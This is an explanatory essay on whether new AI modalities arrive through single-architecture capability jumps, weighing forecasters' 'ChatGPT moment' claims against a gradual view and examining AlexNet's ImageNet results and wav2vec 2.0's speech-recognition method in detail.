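# Do AI capabilities arrive at single-architecture thresholds? The vision, speech and language precedents

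## The threshold claim and its five premises

Artificial intelligence systems work on different kinds of signal, called modalities, such as images, recorded speech, written text, touch, smell and the motions of a robot. Machines that handle images, speech and text are in everyday commercial use, while those that handle touch or smell mostly remain in laboratories. AI forecasters have to say when the next modality will enter everyday commercial use. The threshold claim, one way of forecasting this, treats the change as a single event in which a modality becomes deployable when one architecture, meaning the fixed design of a neural network, crosses one level of capability.

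Three systems fit the claim best and serve as its precedents. AlexNet, an image classifier, won a large recognition contest in 2012. The speech model wav2vec 2.0 and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 both appeared in 2020. On the rival, gradual view, capability and usefulness build up over years from many components, without crossing a single decisive threshold.

### Who forecasts this way

The best-known example comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in a January 5 press release that "The ChatGPT moment for robotics is here" (NVIDIA, 2026). The phrase recalls November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and language models suddenly gained a mass public. In another statement from the same day, quoted in Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), Huang described the moment as "when machines begin to understand, reason and act in the real world", with robotaxis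 among the first to benefit.

Within two years, Huang placed this moment in the future, the present and the past. Sharon Goldman of Fortune noticed that Huang said only "nearly here" in the keynote accompanying the press release, and had said "around the corner" a year earlier. Later in 2026 Huang told Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, that the moment had already happened some years before. 卜 reports in *英伟达差点破产后，黄仁勋悟出了创业最重要的一课* that Huang was thinking of the first time Nvidia generated a video of a hand moving its fingers and picking up a glass. Huang reasoned that if a model could draw the motion, a robot ought to be able to perform it. Nvidia also sells the chips, and the legal notice under its press release lists the moment's arrival among its "forward-looking statements". Huang's remarks are good evidence that people think in terms of such moments, but poor evidence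 of when they happen.

Others in robotics use the same yardstick. According to 财联社's *物理AI进入爆发前夜？* (2026), Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, expects a breakthrough within one to three years and sees matching a model's inputs and outputs to real robots as the main obstacle. The Information's headline *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* compares robots to the language model that preceded GPT-3. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) applies the precedent to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns by trial and reward.

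Forecasts about new senses follow the same pattern. The AI company Zyphra has built ZUNA, a model of EEG signals, which are scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In *ZUNA*, Warner, Mago and colleagues write that they expect thought-to-text to be "the next major modality beyond language, audio, and vision". Osmo, a company that works on smell, writes in *The Multimodality Revolution* that computers can already see, hear, read and write, and must now learn to move, touch and smell.

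None of these people states the threshold claim in full, and some of them mean different things by a "moment". Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, defines it essentially as the point when someone without a robotics degree can teach a robot a task, which concerns users as much as models. Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, reports that Abhinav Gupta, co-founder of the robotics company Skild AI, thinks the moment is real but will arrive one deployment at a time. That is already partly a gradual view. But the forecasters all reason from modalities that have arrived to one that has not.

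The argument from AlexNet, wav2vec 2.0 and GPT-3 has no canonical text either. A closely related argument appears in *Foundation Models for Cross-Domain EEG Analysis Application* (2025), a survey of brain-signal models. It names GPT and LLaMA in language, ViT and Swin Transformer in vision, and wav2vec and Whisper in audio as successes that inspired researchers to try the same with EEG. That list has two models for each modality and omits AlexNet. The five-premise version below is therefore a reconstruction of the argument a forecaster would need to get from the three precedents to a prediction.

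### The terms

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. A training program sets them by repeatedly running the network on examples, comparing the output with the right answer and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the output.

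Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data. It is also a rough guide to the cost of training, because chips and electricity cost money.

The loss is the number that training reduces. For a language model, it depends on the probability the model gave the actual next word. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), and a probability of one half gives 0.69. Raising that probability lowers the loss even when the model's top choice is still the wrong word.

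An error rate is cruder, since it is just the share of answers that are wrong. In the contest that AlexNet won, an answer was wrong if the true label was missing from the program's five best guesses. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives AlexNet's error rate as 15.3 per cent and the next-best method's as 26.2 per cent. Speech researchers calculate a word error rate by adding up the words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, and dividing by the number of words spoken. *wav2vec 2.0* reports word error rates of 4.8 per cent on an easier test set and 8.2 per cent on a harder one, using 53,000 hours of unlabelled audio and only ten minutes of labelled speech.

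That result depended on fine-tuning, a second and shorter round of training. A developer first trains a network on a large body of general data, which is called pretraining, and then trains it further on a small set of examples of the particular task. Barnett and colleagues describe this as the normal way to get the best results in language before GPT-3. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters.

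A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to a series of training runs to describe how a model's error, usually its loss, falls as compute, data or parameters grow. A typical one is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs. Suppose $b$ is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the removable part of the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, and the next factor of ten does the same again. There is no step anywhere in that curve. Particular abilities might still appear in steps, though, because success at a task such as long multiplication need not rise in proportion as the loss falls.

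Much of the disagreement depends on distinguishing a model's architecture from its training recipe and from its size. The architecture is a network's layers and how they connect. The training recipe is everything else about how the network gets its parameters: the data, the objective, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), augmentation (making extra examples, for instance by mirroring photographs) and any fine-tuning. Size is separate, since a lab can build the same architecture small or large. A model's name usually covers all three. For example, "wav2vec 2.0" refers to both a network design and a way of learning from untranscribed speech. GPT-3's design was hardly new. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, recounts that from GPT-2 to GPT-3 researchers scaled up the same architecture, kept the same objective and added data, and an essay on GPT-3,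 *scaling hypothesis*, calls GPT "an old approach".

The other pair of terms distinguishes two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is a level of model size, compute or training at which performance on a task rises abruptly. A deployment threshold is the level of performance at which using a system for a given task is worth its costs and errors. A transcript with eight words wrong in a hundred may be fine for searching old radio programmes but useless as a court record, so the same speech model can be above one deployment threshold and below another.

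Deepu Talla, who runs robotics at Nvidia, compares the threshold to the ten-second qualifying time a sprinter must beat before competing for a gold medal (권 (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"[인터뷰]*). Talla thinks self-driving cars and mobile warehouse robots have passed the threshold, but general-purpose humanoids with five-fingered hands have not. He lists five hurdles to reaching millions of robots: accuracy across tasks, reliability over many repetitions, safety, cost, and people's unease around the machines. A better network helps with some of these but does very little for others.

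### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. In vision, speech and language, performance jumped when the precedent system appeared.
2. One architecture caused each jump.
3. The jump made the modality usable.
4. The three cases are representative of how modalities develop.
5. The next modality resembles them.

If all five premises hold, the next modality will become usable when some architecture produces a jump in it, and forecasters should focus on spotting that architecture.

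A jump is better measured against the earlier trend than against a competing method. AlexNet's lead of eleven percentage points was over the runner-up, and a large gap of this kind can open in a year of ordinary progress if the runner-up is weak. A discontinuity is a jump beyond the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If errors had been falling by two points a year and then fell by ten in one year, the field made five years of progress in one, which is a discontinuity of four years. Supporting the premise requires such a figure for each of the three modalities.

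The architecture deserves the credit only if an older design with the same data, compute and training recipe would have fallen well short. Researchers often express the value of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the gain is ten, the old method would need ten times as much compute to match the new one. In its strong sense, the premise requires a gain so large that no feasible amount of extra compute could have made up for using the older design. GPT-3 is a difficult case for this premise because its design came from its predecessor. A defender can reply that the architecture reached the threshold only once it was big enough. That reply keeps the wording of the threshold claim but gives scale most of the causal credit.

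The usability claim is about particular jobs, so supporting it requires examples of uses that were not worth the trouble before the jump and were worth it soon after, without a string of further inventions in between. This is hard to show for speech. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a 2025 survey, describes "a decisive transition" from specialised pipelines to general speech models, which sounds like a threshold, but it credits a group of systems, including wav2vec, HuBERT, WavLM, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, whose papers span 2019 to 2023.

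The fourth premise concerns the reference class, the set of cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. If AlexNet is famous because it produced a jump in capability, then a list of famous systems will contain many jumps even if jumps are rare. A fair test would choose the modalities before looking at their histories.

The threshold claim requires the next modality to resemble the old ones in whatever made their jumps possible, most obviously the supply of data. Text, photographs and recorded speech existed in enormous quantities before anyone trained a large network on them. Osmo concedes that data on smell must first "be amassed", Warner and colleagues describe EEG datasets as small and scattered across institutions, and Vedder calls robot learning "science rich and data poor". All of them expect their modality to arrive, but they report that it lacks the ready supply of data that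 the earlier ones had.

Some of the premises can be true while others are false. A jump can be real and owe little to architecture, as when a lab trains a familiar design on far more data. A new architecture can also cause a real jump that still leaves the modality below the level needed for deployment. And a modality can become usable without a jump, when slow improvement finally reaches the level that buyers need. The premises about cause and usability both presuppose a jump, but neither depends on the other. The three cases could also be unrepresentative even if their histories went exactly as the threshold claim requires. A forecast could still be sound if its target closely resembled one of them. If robot control turned out to be very like language, language alone would be a decent guide to it, even if both were unusual among modalities.

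Confidence in the argument also falls quickly because it needs all five premises. A forecaster who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all five together a chance of $0.8^5$, or about one in three. This limits what the precedents can support, but the next modality might still arrive through a single architecture for reasons unrelated to AlexNet.

### The gradual view

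The gradual view is stronger if it accepts that breakthroughs happen. On this version, a modality advances because data, compute, architectures, training methods and engineering all improve at once, and each makes the others more useful. One component occasionally improves by a large step, but the modality's overall capability still builds up over years and passes the deployment thresholds for different jobs at different dates. People later remember the capability as arriving on the date it passed the threshold for some very visible job.

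Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* covers much of this. It argues that the pace of AI progress so far has depended on a continuing supply of promising ideas, which exponentially growing effort has made possible. Running out of ideas would be a reason to expect a slowdown. The essay also allows for perhaps two massive breaks in trend in about twenty years: deep learning at substantial scale, starting with AlexNet, and, less certainly, the scaling up of generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1. The LessWrong copy, *trust me bro just one more rl scale up*, estimates that reinforcement learning and reasoning models probably made 2025 somewhat faster than trend without amounting to a third break. Compared with the three precedents, this list keeps AlexNet, dates the language break to GPT-1 instead of GPT-3, and omits speech.

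The history of language models after GPT-2 fits the gradual view well. Vedder expects robot learning to follow the path of language, yet writes that architecture has "mostly taken a back seat" since then. Vedder says researchers first scraped more of the web, then cleaned the data (which cut one widely used collection from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes by removing repeated passages, cookie notices and the like), then bought expert-written examples, and then turned to reinforcement learning. ChatGPT came out during this period. Goldman writes in Fortune that its underlying models had existed for several years and that its breakthrough owed a good deal to the user experience.

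The weakness of the gradual view is that it can explain any jump, however large, because every jump has several ingredients that a proponent can list. To be worth testing, the view needs a condition under which it would be wrong. A reasonable test is whether, without any single architecture but with the rest of the field unchanged, the modality would have reached its main uses no more than a couple of years later. If the lack of one design would have delayed them by a decade, the threshold claim is right for that modality.

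### One past, two forecasts

People who hold the two views can agree about everything that has happened and still disagree about what comes next. Suppose machines that grade fruit from photographs start with an error rate of 32 per cent, which halves every two years and reaches 8 per cent in year four. In year five a new architecture cuts it to 4 per cent, instead of the 5.7 per cent the trend would have given. Packing houses need an error rate of 5 per cent or lower, so they begin to buy the machines.

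Ada and Ben agree on the figures. Ada, who holds the threshold claim, points out that people began buying the machines only when the new architecture came. Ben holds the gradual view, because the old trend would have reached 5 per cent about four months later without it.

Now Ada and Ben have to forecast when machines will be able to grade fruit by smell. The error rate is 20 per cent and has also been halving every two years, and the packing houses still want 5 per cent. Ben extends the trend and predicts four years. Ada thinks the present methods are the wrong kind and that the date depends on when somebody finds the right architecture, which she gives a one in ten chance each year. She therefore expects a 19 per cent chance of usable machines within two years, while Ben thinks there is almost no chance. She also expects a 35 per cent chance that the packers will still be waiting after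 ten years, six years after Ben's date. Her forecast doesn't reach even odds of usable machines until the seventh year.

They also watch for different things. A smell dataset ten times larger than any before would make Ben bring his date forward but would barely change Ada's. A year without improvement would worry Ben, but Ada would learn nothing from it. If a new architecture cut the error from 20 per cent to 14, Ben would count it as a year of ordinary progress and shorten his forecast from four years to three. Ada would want to know whether this was the architecture she was waiting for, and if it was, she might shorten hers from seven years to one. A packing house that trusts Ben can plan its hiring from a trend line. If Ada is right, the line won't help it plan, and it may get only a few months' warning.

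## Vision: how large a jump AlexNet was

AlexNet's jump is easier to measure than most because it came in an annual contest that scored every entry on the same photographs. The contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, ran from 2010 to 2017. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe its rules in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Each team received about 1.2 million training photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories. Its program then had to label at least 100,000 more, whose labels the organisers withheld. The contest allowed five guesses per photograph because many photographs show several things but carry only one label.

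The winners in 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. Researchers wrote formulas that turned a photograph into a list of measurements, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch. A training program then fitted a fairly simple classifier to those measurements. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. The runner-up in 2012, a team from the University of Tokyo, took the same general approach and got 26.2%. AlexNet, the entry from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, learned its own measurements from the pixels and got 15.3%.

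### The design

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with eight layers of trainable weights. The first five are convolutional. They slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the kernel by the kernel's weights and adds the results, so the output is large wherever the image resembles the kernel's pattern. The last three layers are fully connected, so each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before.

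| Layer | Size | What follows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 kernels, 11 × 11 | normalisation, pooling |
| 2, convolutional | 256 kernels, 5 × 5 | normalisation, pooling |
| 3, convolutional | 384 kernels, 3 × 3 | nothing further |
| 4, convolutional | 384 kernels, 3 × 3 | nothing further |
| 5, convolutional | 256 kernels, 3 × 3 | pooling |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | dropout, during training |
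| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | dropout, during training |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 units, one per category | conversion to probabilities |

After training, the kernels in the first layer responded to edges at various angles and to blobs of colour. Later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Pooling shrinks the output by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and normalisation reduces a kernel's output where other kernels are responding strongly. Each unit in the first seven layers applies a rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

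The network has 60 million parameters, most of them in the sixth layer. The convolutional layers need comparatively few because a kernel uses the same weights at every position. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that also do this kind of arithmetic quickly. Training took five or six days and went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times.

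### Why some sources give 16.4%

The 15.3% error came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single network of the design above had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five similar networks reduced it to 16.4%. The other two networks had an extra convolutional layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained them on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories, then fine-tuned them on the contest's photographs.

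Russakovsky and colleagues list AlexNet's error rate as 16.4% using only the contest's data and 15.3% with extra data. The lower figure is more famous, but 16.4% is the fairer comparison with the runner-up, which used only the contest's data. Using 16.4% reduces AlexNet's lead from 10.9 percentage points to 9.8. Both entries averaged several classifiers, but a single AlexNet network would still have beaten the runner-up by eight points.

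### The jump in years of progress

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measured AlexNet's discontinuity in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020). Applied to AlexNet, the rule in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives

$$D = \frac{m_{2012} - m_{2011}}{m_{2011} - m_{2010}} - 1$$

where $m$ is the best performance in each year's contest and $D$ is the discontinuity in years. The bottom of the fraction is one year of earlier progress, and the 1 takes off the year that passed between the 2011 and 2012 contests.

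The best raw error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier pace, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so the discontinuity is 2.9 years.

On a logarithmic scale, halving the error counts the same whether it starts at 28% or at 2%. The base-2 logarithms of the three error rates are 4.82, 4.69 and 4.04. They fell by 0.128 in the first year and 0.654 in the second, which is 5.1 times as much. The second year therefore brought about five years of progress at the first year's rate, a discontinuity of about four years.

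The number of photographs a program labels per mistake, which is the reciprocal of its error rate, rose from 3.55 to 3.88 and then to 6.10. The second rise is 6.7 times the first, so the discontinuity is equivalent to about six years of progress at the earlier rate.

The estimates differ because each scale extends the past trend differently. A straight line through the raw error rates reaches AlexNet's 16.4% in 2015, but it also reaches zero in 2022 and then goes negative, which is impossible. AI Impacts prefers the other two scales because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. On those scales the error rate falls more slowly as it gets lower, so the old trend would have taken longer to reach AlexNet's result. Four to six years of progress is therefore a better estimate of the jump than three.

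The choice of AlexNet result matters about as much as the choice of scale. The same formula gives these discontinuities, in years:

| AlexNet result | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks, contest data (16.4%) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Seven networks, extra data (15.3%) | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| One network (18.2%) | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| One network, 2010 test photographs (17.0%) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

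The contest's tests differed slightly from year to year, because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and swapped another 90 for dog breeds in 2012. The last row avoids this problem by using only the 2010 photographs, on which Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a network. The best contest entry that year had an error rate of 28.2%, and the best result published since then was 25.7%. The jump is smaller on this fixed test than in the first row, partly because the last row compares a single network with averaged systems.

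All of these figures depend on a trend with only two earlier points, one year apart. If the best entry in 2011 had got 24.8% instead of 25.8%, the jump on raw error would be 1.5 years. At 26.8% it would be 6.4 years. One team's luck could easily change the 2011 result by a percentage point. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous" for this reason. It still concludes that the jump was under ten years, its minimum for a substantial discontinuity. By comparison, its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events in the history of technology with robust jumps of more than a century.

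The years after 2012 make AlexNet look less like an isolated leap. It cut the best error rate by 36%, compared with 9% the year before. The winners of the next three contests, from 2013 to 2015, cut it by a further 29%, 43% and 46%, so two of those three years brought more proportional progress than AlexNet did. The first premise of the threshold claim, that performance jumped when the precedent system appeared, holds for vision in the sense that 2012 was a sharp break from the year before. But 2012 also began a period of faster improvement, and most of the fall in error came after AlexNet.

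### Where the gain came from

If one architecture caused the jump, removing its new features should remove most of the gain. Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several parts of the design this way. Normalisation lowered the error rate by 1.2 points, and overlapping the pooling neighbourhoods lowered it by 0.3. If those effects add together, a network with neither would have had an error rate of about 18.5% on the 2010 photographs, still far below the previous best of 25.7%. Using two GPUs made room for twice as many kernels in most of the convolutional layers, which lowered the error rate by another 1.2 points compared with a smaller network on one GPU.

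Depth mattered too. Removing any of the middle convolutional layers added about two percentage points to the top-1 error, a stricter measure that allows only one guess. The rectifier mainly made training faster. A small test network with rectifiers reached a given level of training error six times faster than one with the older, S-shaped function. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without the rectifier.

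The largest measured effect came from the training recipe. A network with 60 million parameters can overfit, meaning that it fits its 1.2 million training photographs very closely but does badly on new ones. To limit overfitting, AlexNet's developers also trained it on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the photographs. The recolouring alone reduced the top-1 error by more than a percentage point. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers each time the network sees a training example, so that no unit can rely on particular other units being present.

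Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, measured the effect of dropout a few months before the contest. They trained a network similar to AlexNet, also with five convolutional layers, on the 2010 photographs. Its top-1 error was 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it, while the best earlier system, which used hand-designed measurements, had got 45.7%. So the network beat the old methods only when it was trained with dropout. The comparison is a little unfair to the version without dropout, because Hinton and colleagues had chosen the design that worked best with it. Even so, it is hard to give the architecture sole credit for a lead that disappeared without dropout.

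The main parts of the architecture were also old. Kunihiko Fukushima had built an early convolutional network, the neocognitron, by 1980. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network, essentially a small AlexNet, to read handwriting. They used backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to find how each weight should change.

Krizhevsky's team was also not the first to train convolutional networks on GPUs. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), by Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland, cites work from 2009 in which GPUs trained these networks about a hundred times faster than ordinary processors. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (January 2011), by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, reported the best results published by then on three small image benchmarks. Later that year the group won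 a traffic-sign recognition contest with an error rate of 0.56%, against 1.19% for people, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber was a member of the group and is not a neutral historian of it.

The Swiss group had lacked a test on anything like ImageNet's scale. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, recall that the most popular object-recognition dataset had only twenty categories when Fei-Fei Li's team began work, and that most people in the field were focused on algorithms instead of data. Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, traces the project to Li's arrival at Princeton in January 2007, where her office was next to the linguist Christiane Fellbaum's. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. Between 2007 and 2009,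 the team hired about 50,000 people in 167 countries through an online marketplace to check and label the photographs.

Data cannot be the whole explanation either, because five other teams entered the 2012 contest with the same 1.2 million photographs and none got below 26% error. The convolutional design mattered, and a defender of the threshold claim can fairly say that nothing else available at the time would have done as well. But the design had existed for more than twenty years. By 2012, researchers had gained a large enough dataset, fast enough chips and a way to control overfitting.

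### From contest to products

AlexNet still got about one photograph in six wrong. Matthew Zeiler's company Clarifai brought the error down to 11.7% in 2013, and Google's GoogLeNet reached 6.7% in 2014. In February 2015, Microsoft's *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported 4.94%. The paper attributes the progress of those years to many changes, including deeper and wider networks, new activation functions, better protection against overfitting, and more data. It also introduced a better way of setting the weights before training, which allowed a 30-layer network to train successfully when the same network had learned nothing with an older method.

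The same team won the 2015 contest with an error rate of 3.57%. Their winning design, ResNet, dealt with a strange problem, which was that adding layers to an already deep network made it worse even on its own training photographs. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, solved it by adding shortcuts. If $x$ is the input to a small group of layers and $F(x)$ is what the layers compute, the group passes on

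$$y = F(x) + x$$

so the layers have to learn only a correction to their input. If no correction is needed, they can simply output something close to zero.

Shortcuts added no parameters and almost no computation, which allowed an unusually clean test of architecture. Without them, a 34-layer network had a higher top-1 error than an 18-layer one, 28.5% against 27.9%. With them, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. The largest ResNet had 152 layers but needed less computation per image than a well-known 19-layer network from 2014. AlexNet had eight layers and depended on dropout, which ResNet did not use, so if vision crossed a threshold in 2015, it did so with a very different architecture from AlexNet's.

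Many accounts place a threshold there because both 2015 results beat a human benchmark of 5.1%, which was one person's score. Russakovsky and colleagues had two people practise on the categories and then label test photographs, at about one a minute. The one who practised on 500 photographs got 5.1% of 1,500 wrong. The other practised on 100 and got 12.0% of 258 wrong, often because the right category had not come to mind. With a sample of 1,500, chance alone could move the first score by about a point in either direction, so 4.94% was effectively a tie. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five less practised people had a median error of 19%. By that standard, AlexNet passed ordinary human performance in 2012, and researchers took another three years to match a well-trained person.

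Companies began deploying neural networks before either human benchmark had settled the matter. Li and Krishna recall that Google and Facebook did so after AlexNet's win, while researchers were switching to them over about a year. That would put the first mass products at roughly 2013, when the best contest error was still around 12%. The date is loose, but it supports the third premise, that the jump made the modality usable, at least for some jobs. One example is searching and sorting personal photographs, since a search that misses one picture in eight is still much better than scrolling through thousands.

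Other applications took longer to become practical. Driving software, for example, must locate a pedestrian as well as recognise one. The contest tested this ability in a separate task, where a program had to name an object and draw a box around it. AlexNet failed on 34% of photographs, and the best entry in 2014 still failed on 25%, when the error for naming alone was below 7%. In medical imaging, the obstacle was training data. Li and Krishna point out that ImageNet contains nothing that would teach a program to find tumours, and that only scarce and expensive experts can label such images. A single date for when vision became usable would ignore most of these differences.

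### The change in what researchers worked on

A defender of the threshold claim can reply that all these measurements miss AlexNet's main effect, which was on other researchers. An error curve shows how well the best program did each year, but not how many people changed their minds about what to build next. Before 2012 most researchers regarded neural networks as a minor approach to vision. Twenty-four teams entered the contest in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. By 2014 almost all teams did. Li and Krishna call the win "a watershed moment" and write that within a year almost every AI paper was about neural networks.

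This is the best argument for AlexNet's importance, and it fits the steep fall in error after 2012. If the best error rate had kept falling by 8.5% a year, as it did between 2010 and 2011, it would not have reached ResNet's 3.57% until about 2033. By that estimate, AlexNet saved the field almost two decades.

The estimate assumes, though, that nobody else would have tried a large convolutional network on ImageNet in all that time, which is very hard to believe. The dataset was free, GPUs were getting faster every year, and Cireşan's group was already winning contests with the same kind of network. Another team would probably have combined these within a few years. The defender's one remaining good answer is that the group's results were public in 2011 and had not persuaded the field, which apparently took a large win on a test that most vision researchers respected.

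AlexNet provided a convincing demonstration, and its architecture was only part of what made it convincing. A forecaster in 2011 would have seen little sign in the ImageNet error rates that a sharp drop was coming. The traffic-sign contest was a better clue, because a convolutional network trained on GPUs had already made half as many mistakes there as people did.

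## Speech: whether wav2vec 2.0 made recognition usable

Speech recognition systems usually learn from recordings paired with transcripts, which people have to type. In June 2020 Alexei Baevski, Henry Zhou and two colleagues at Facebook AI (now part of Meta) published wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns mostly from recordings alone and then needs only a little transcribed speech. By then people had been dictating searches and messages to their phones for almost a decade.

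### How wav2vec 2.0 works

The first stage of training, pretraining, uses only audio. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, describe its steps:

1. The input is the raw waveform, a list of thousands of air-pressure readings for each second of sound. Most recognisers start instead from a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each pitch over time, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks such hand-built processing was essential to their success.
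2. Convolutional layers slide along the waveform, much as AlexNet's slide across a picture. Every 20 milliseconds they produce a list of numbers, $z_t$, which describes about 25 milliseconds of sound.
3. A quantiser assigns each $z_t$ to an entry, $q_t$, in a limited inventory of sound units. The network learns this inventory during training.
4. The training program masks (blanks out) random stretches of the $z_t$ and passes the sequence to a transformer, a kind of network in which each position can draw on information from all the others. The transformer produces a new list of numbers, $c_t$, for each position. At a masked position, $c_t$ can depend only on the surrounding sound.
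5. For each masked position, the program compares $c_t$ with the true unit $q_t$ and with 100 wrong ones, which it takes from other masked positions in the same recording.

The loss at that position is low when $c_t$ resembles the true unit much more than the wrong ones:

$$\ell_t = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde q)/\kappa)}$$

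Here $Q_t$ is the set of 101 candidates and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The constant $\kappa$, set at 0.1, exaggerates the differences between candidates. This formula is called a contrastive loss. If the network cannot tell the candidates apart, each gets a probability of 1 in 101 and the loss is 4.6. If the similarity is 0.8 for the true unit and 0.2 for each of the others, the true unit gets a probability of 80% and the loss falls to 0.22. To reach a low loss, the network must learn which sounds tend to occur together in speech.

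The second stage is fine-tuning on transcribed recordings. The developer discards the quantiser and adds an output layer that gives a probability for each letter and for a blank at every 20-millisecond step. A transcript lists the letters but not their timing, so the training program adds up the probabilities of every timing that would produce the right text. A program then reads the output by merging repeated letters and removing the blanks, so "hh-e-ll-lo", where hyphens mark blanks, becomes "hello".

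### The results on LibriSpeech

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the heating off in the kitchen" and the transcript reads "turn the eating of the kitchen", two words are wrong and one is missing, so the error rate is 3/7, or 43%. The rate can exceed 100% if a program inserts many words. Character error rate is the same calculation with letters in place of words. It is usually much lower, and it suits comparisons between languages because some languages have far longer words than others.

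The word error rate counts formatting differences as mistakes even when a human reader would not. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that standardising the text before scoring cut the measured error rate by up to half on some test sets. Small differences in error rate between systems can therefore come from formatting rather than recognition accuracy.

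Baevski's team pretrained wav2vec 2.0 on 53,000 hours of unlabelled audio. They tested it mainly on LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of audiobook readings with an easier test set called "clean" and a harder one called "other".

| Transcribed speech for fine-tuning | Clean | Other |
|---|---|---|
| All of LibriSpeech's training set | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Ten minutes | 4.8% | 8.2% |

Zhou and colleagues gave slightly higher error rates for ten minutes of transcripts, 5.2% and 8.6%, when they announced the model's release in September 2020. With one hour of transcripts, the model beat the best earlier result with 100 hours. All these results relied on a separate language model, trained on text, to choose between transcripts that sounded alike.

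### Speech recognition before 2020

Google offered voice search on phones in 2008, Apple built Siri into the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon released Alexa in 2014. Hannun (2021) recalls in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* that most people rarely used speech recognition before 2010. By 2021, many used it every day to search, send messages and talk to assistants.

Speech recognisers in the early 2010s had several separate parts. An acoustic model estimated which speech sound each slice of audio contained, a dictionary listed the sounds in each word, and a language model favoured likely sequences of words. Around 2011 and 2012, researchers replaced the older statistical formulas in the acoustic model with deep neural networks. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) credits these networks with the first breakthrough on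 conversational speech.

End-to-end systems then replaced most of the separate parts with a single network that turns audio into text. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, 2015) did this for both English and Mandarin. The team made training seven times faster, which cut experiments from weeks to days and helped them find better designs. Their system got 5.3% of words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean test, compared with 5.8% for people. The team suspected that there was "little room" for further progress on clear read speech without more specialised training. Radford and colleagues point out that the best error rate on that test then fell by 73%, to 1.4% in 2021.

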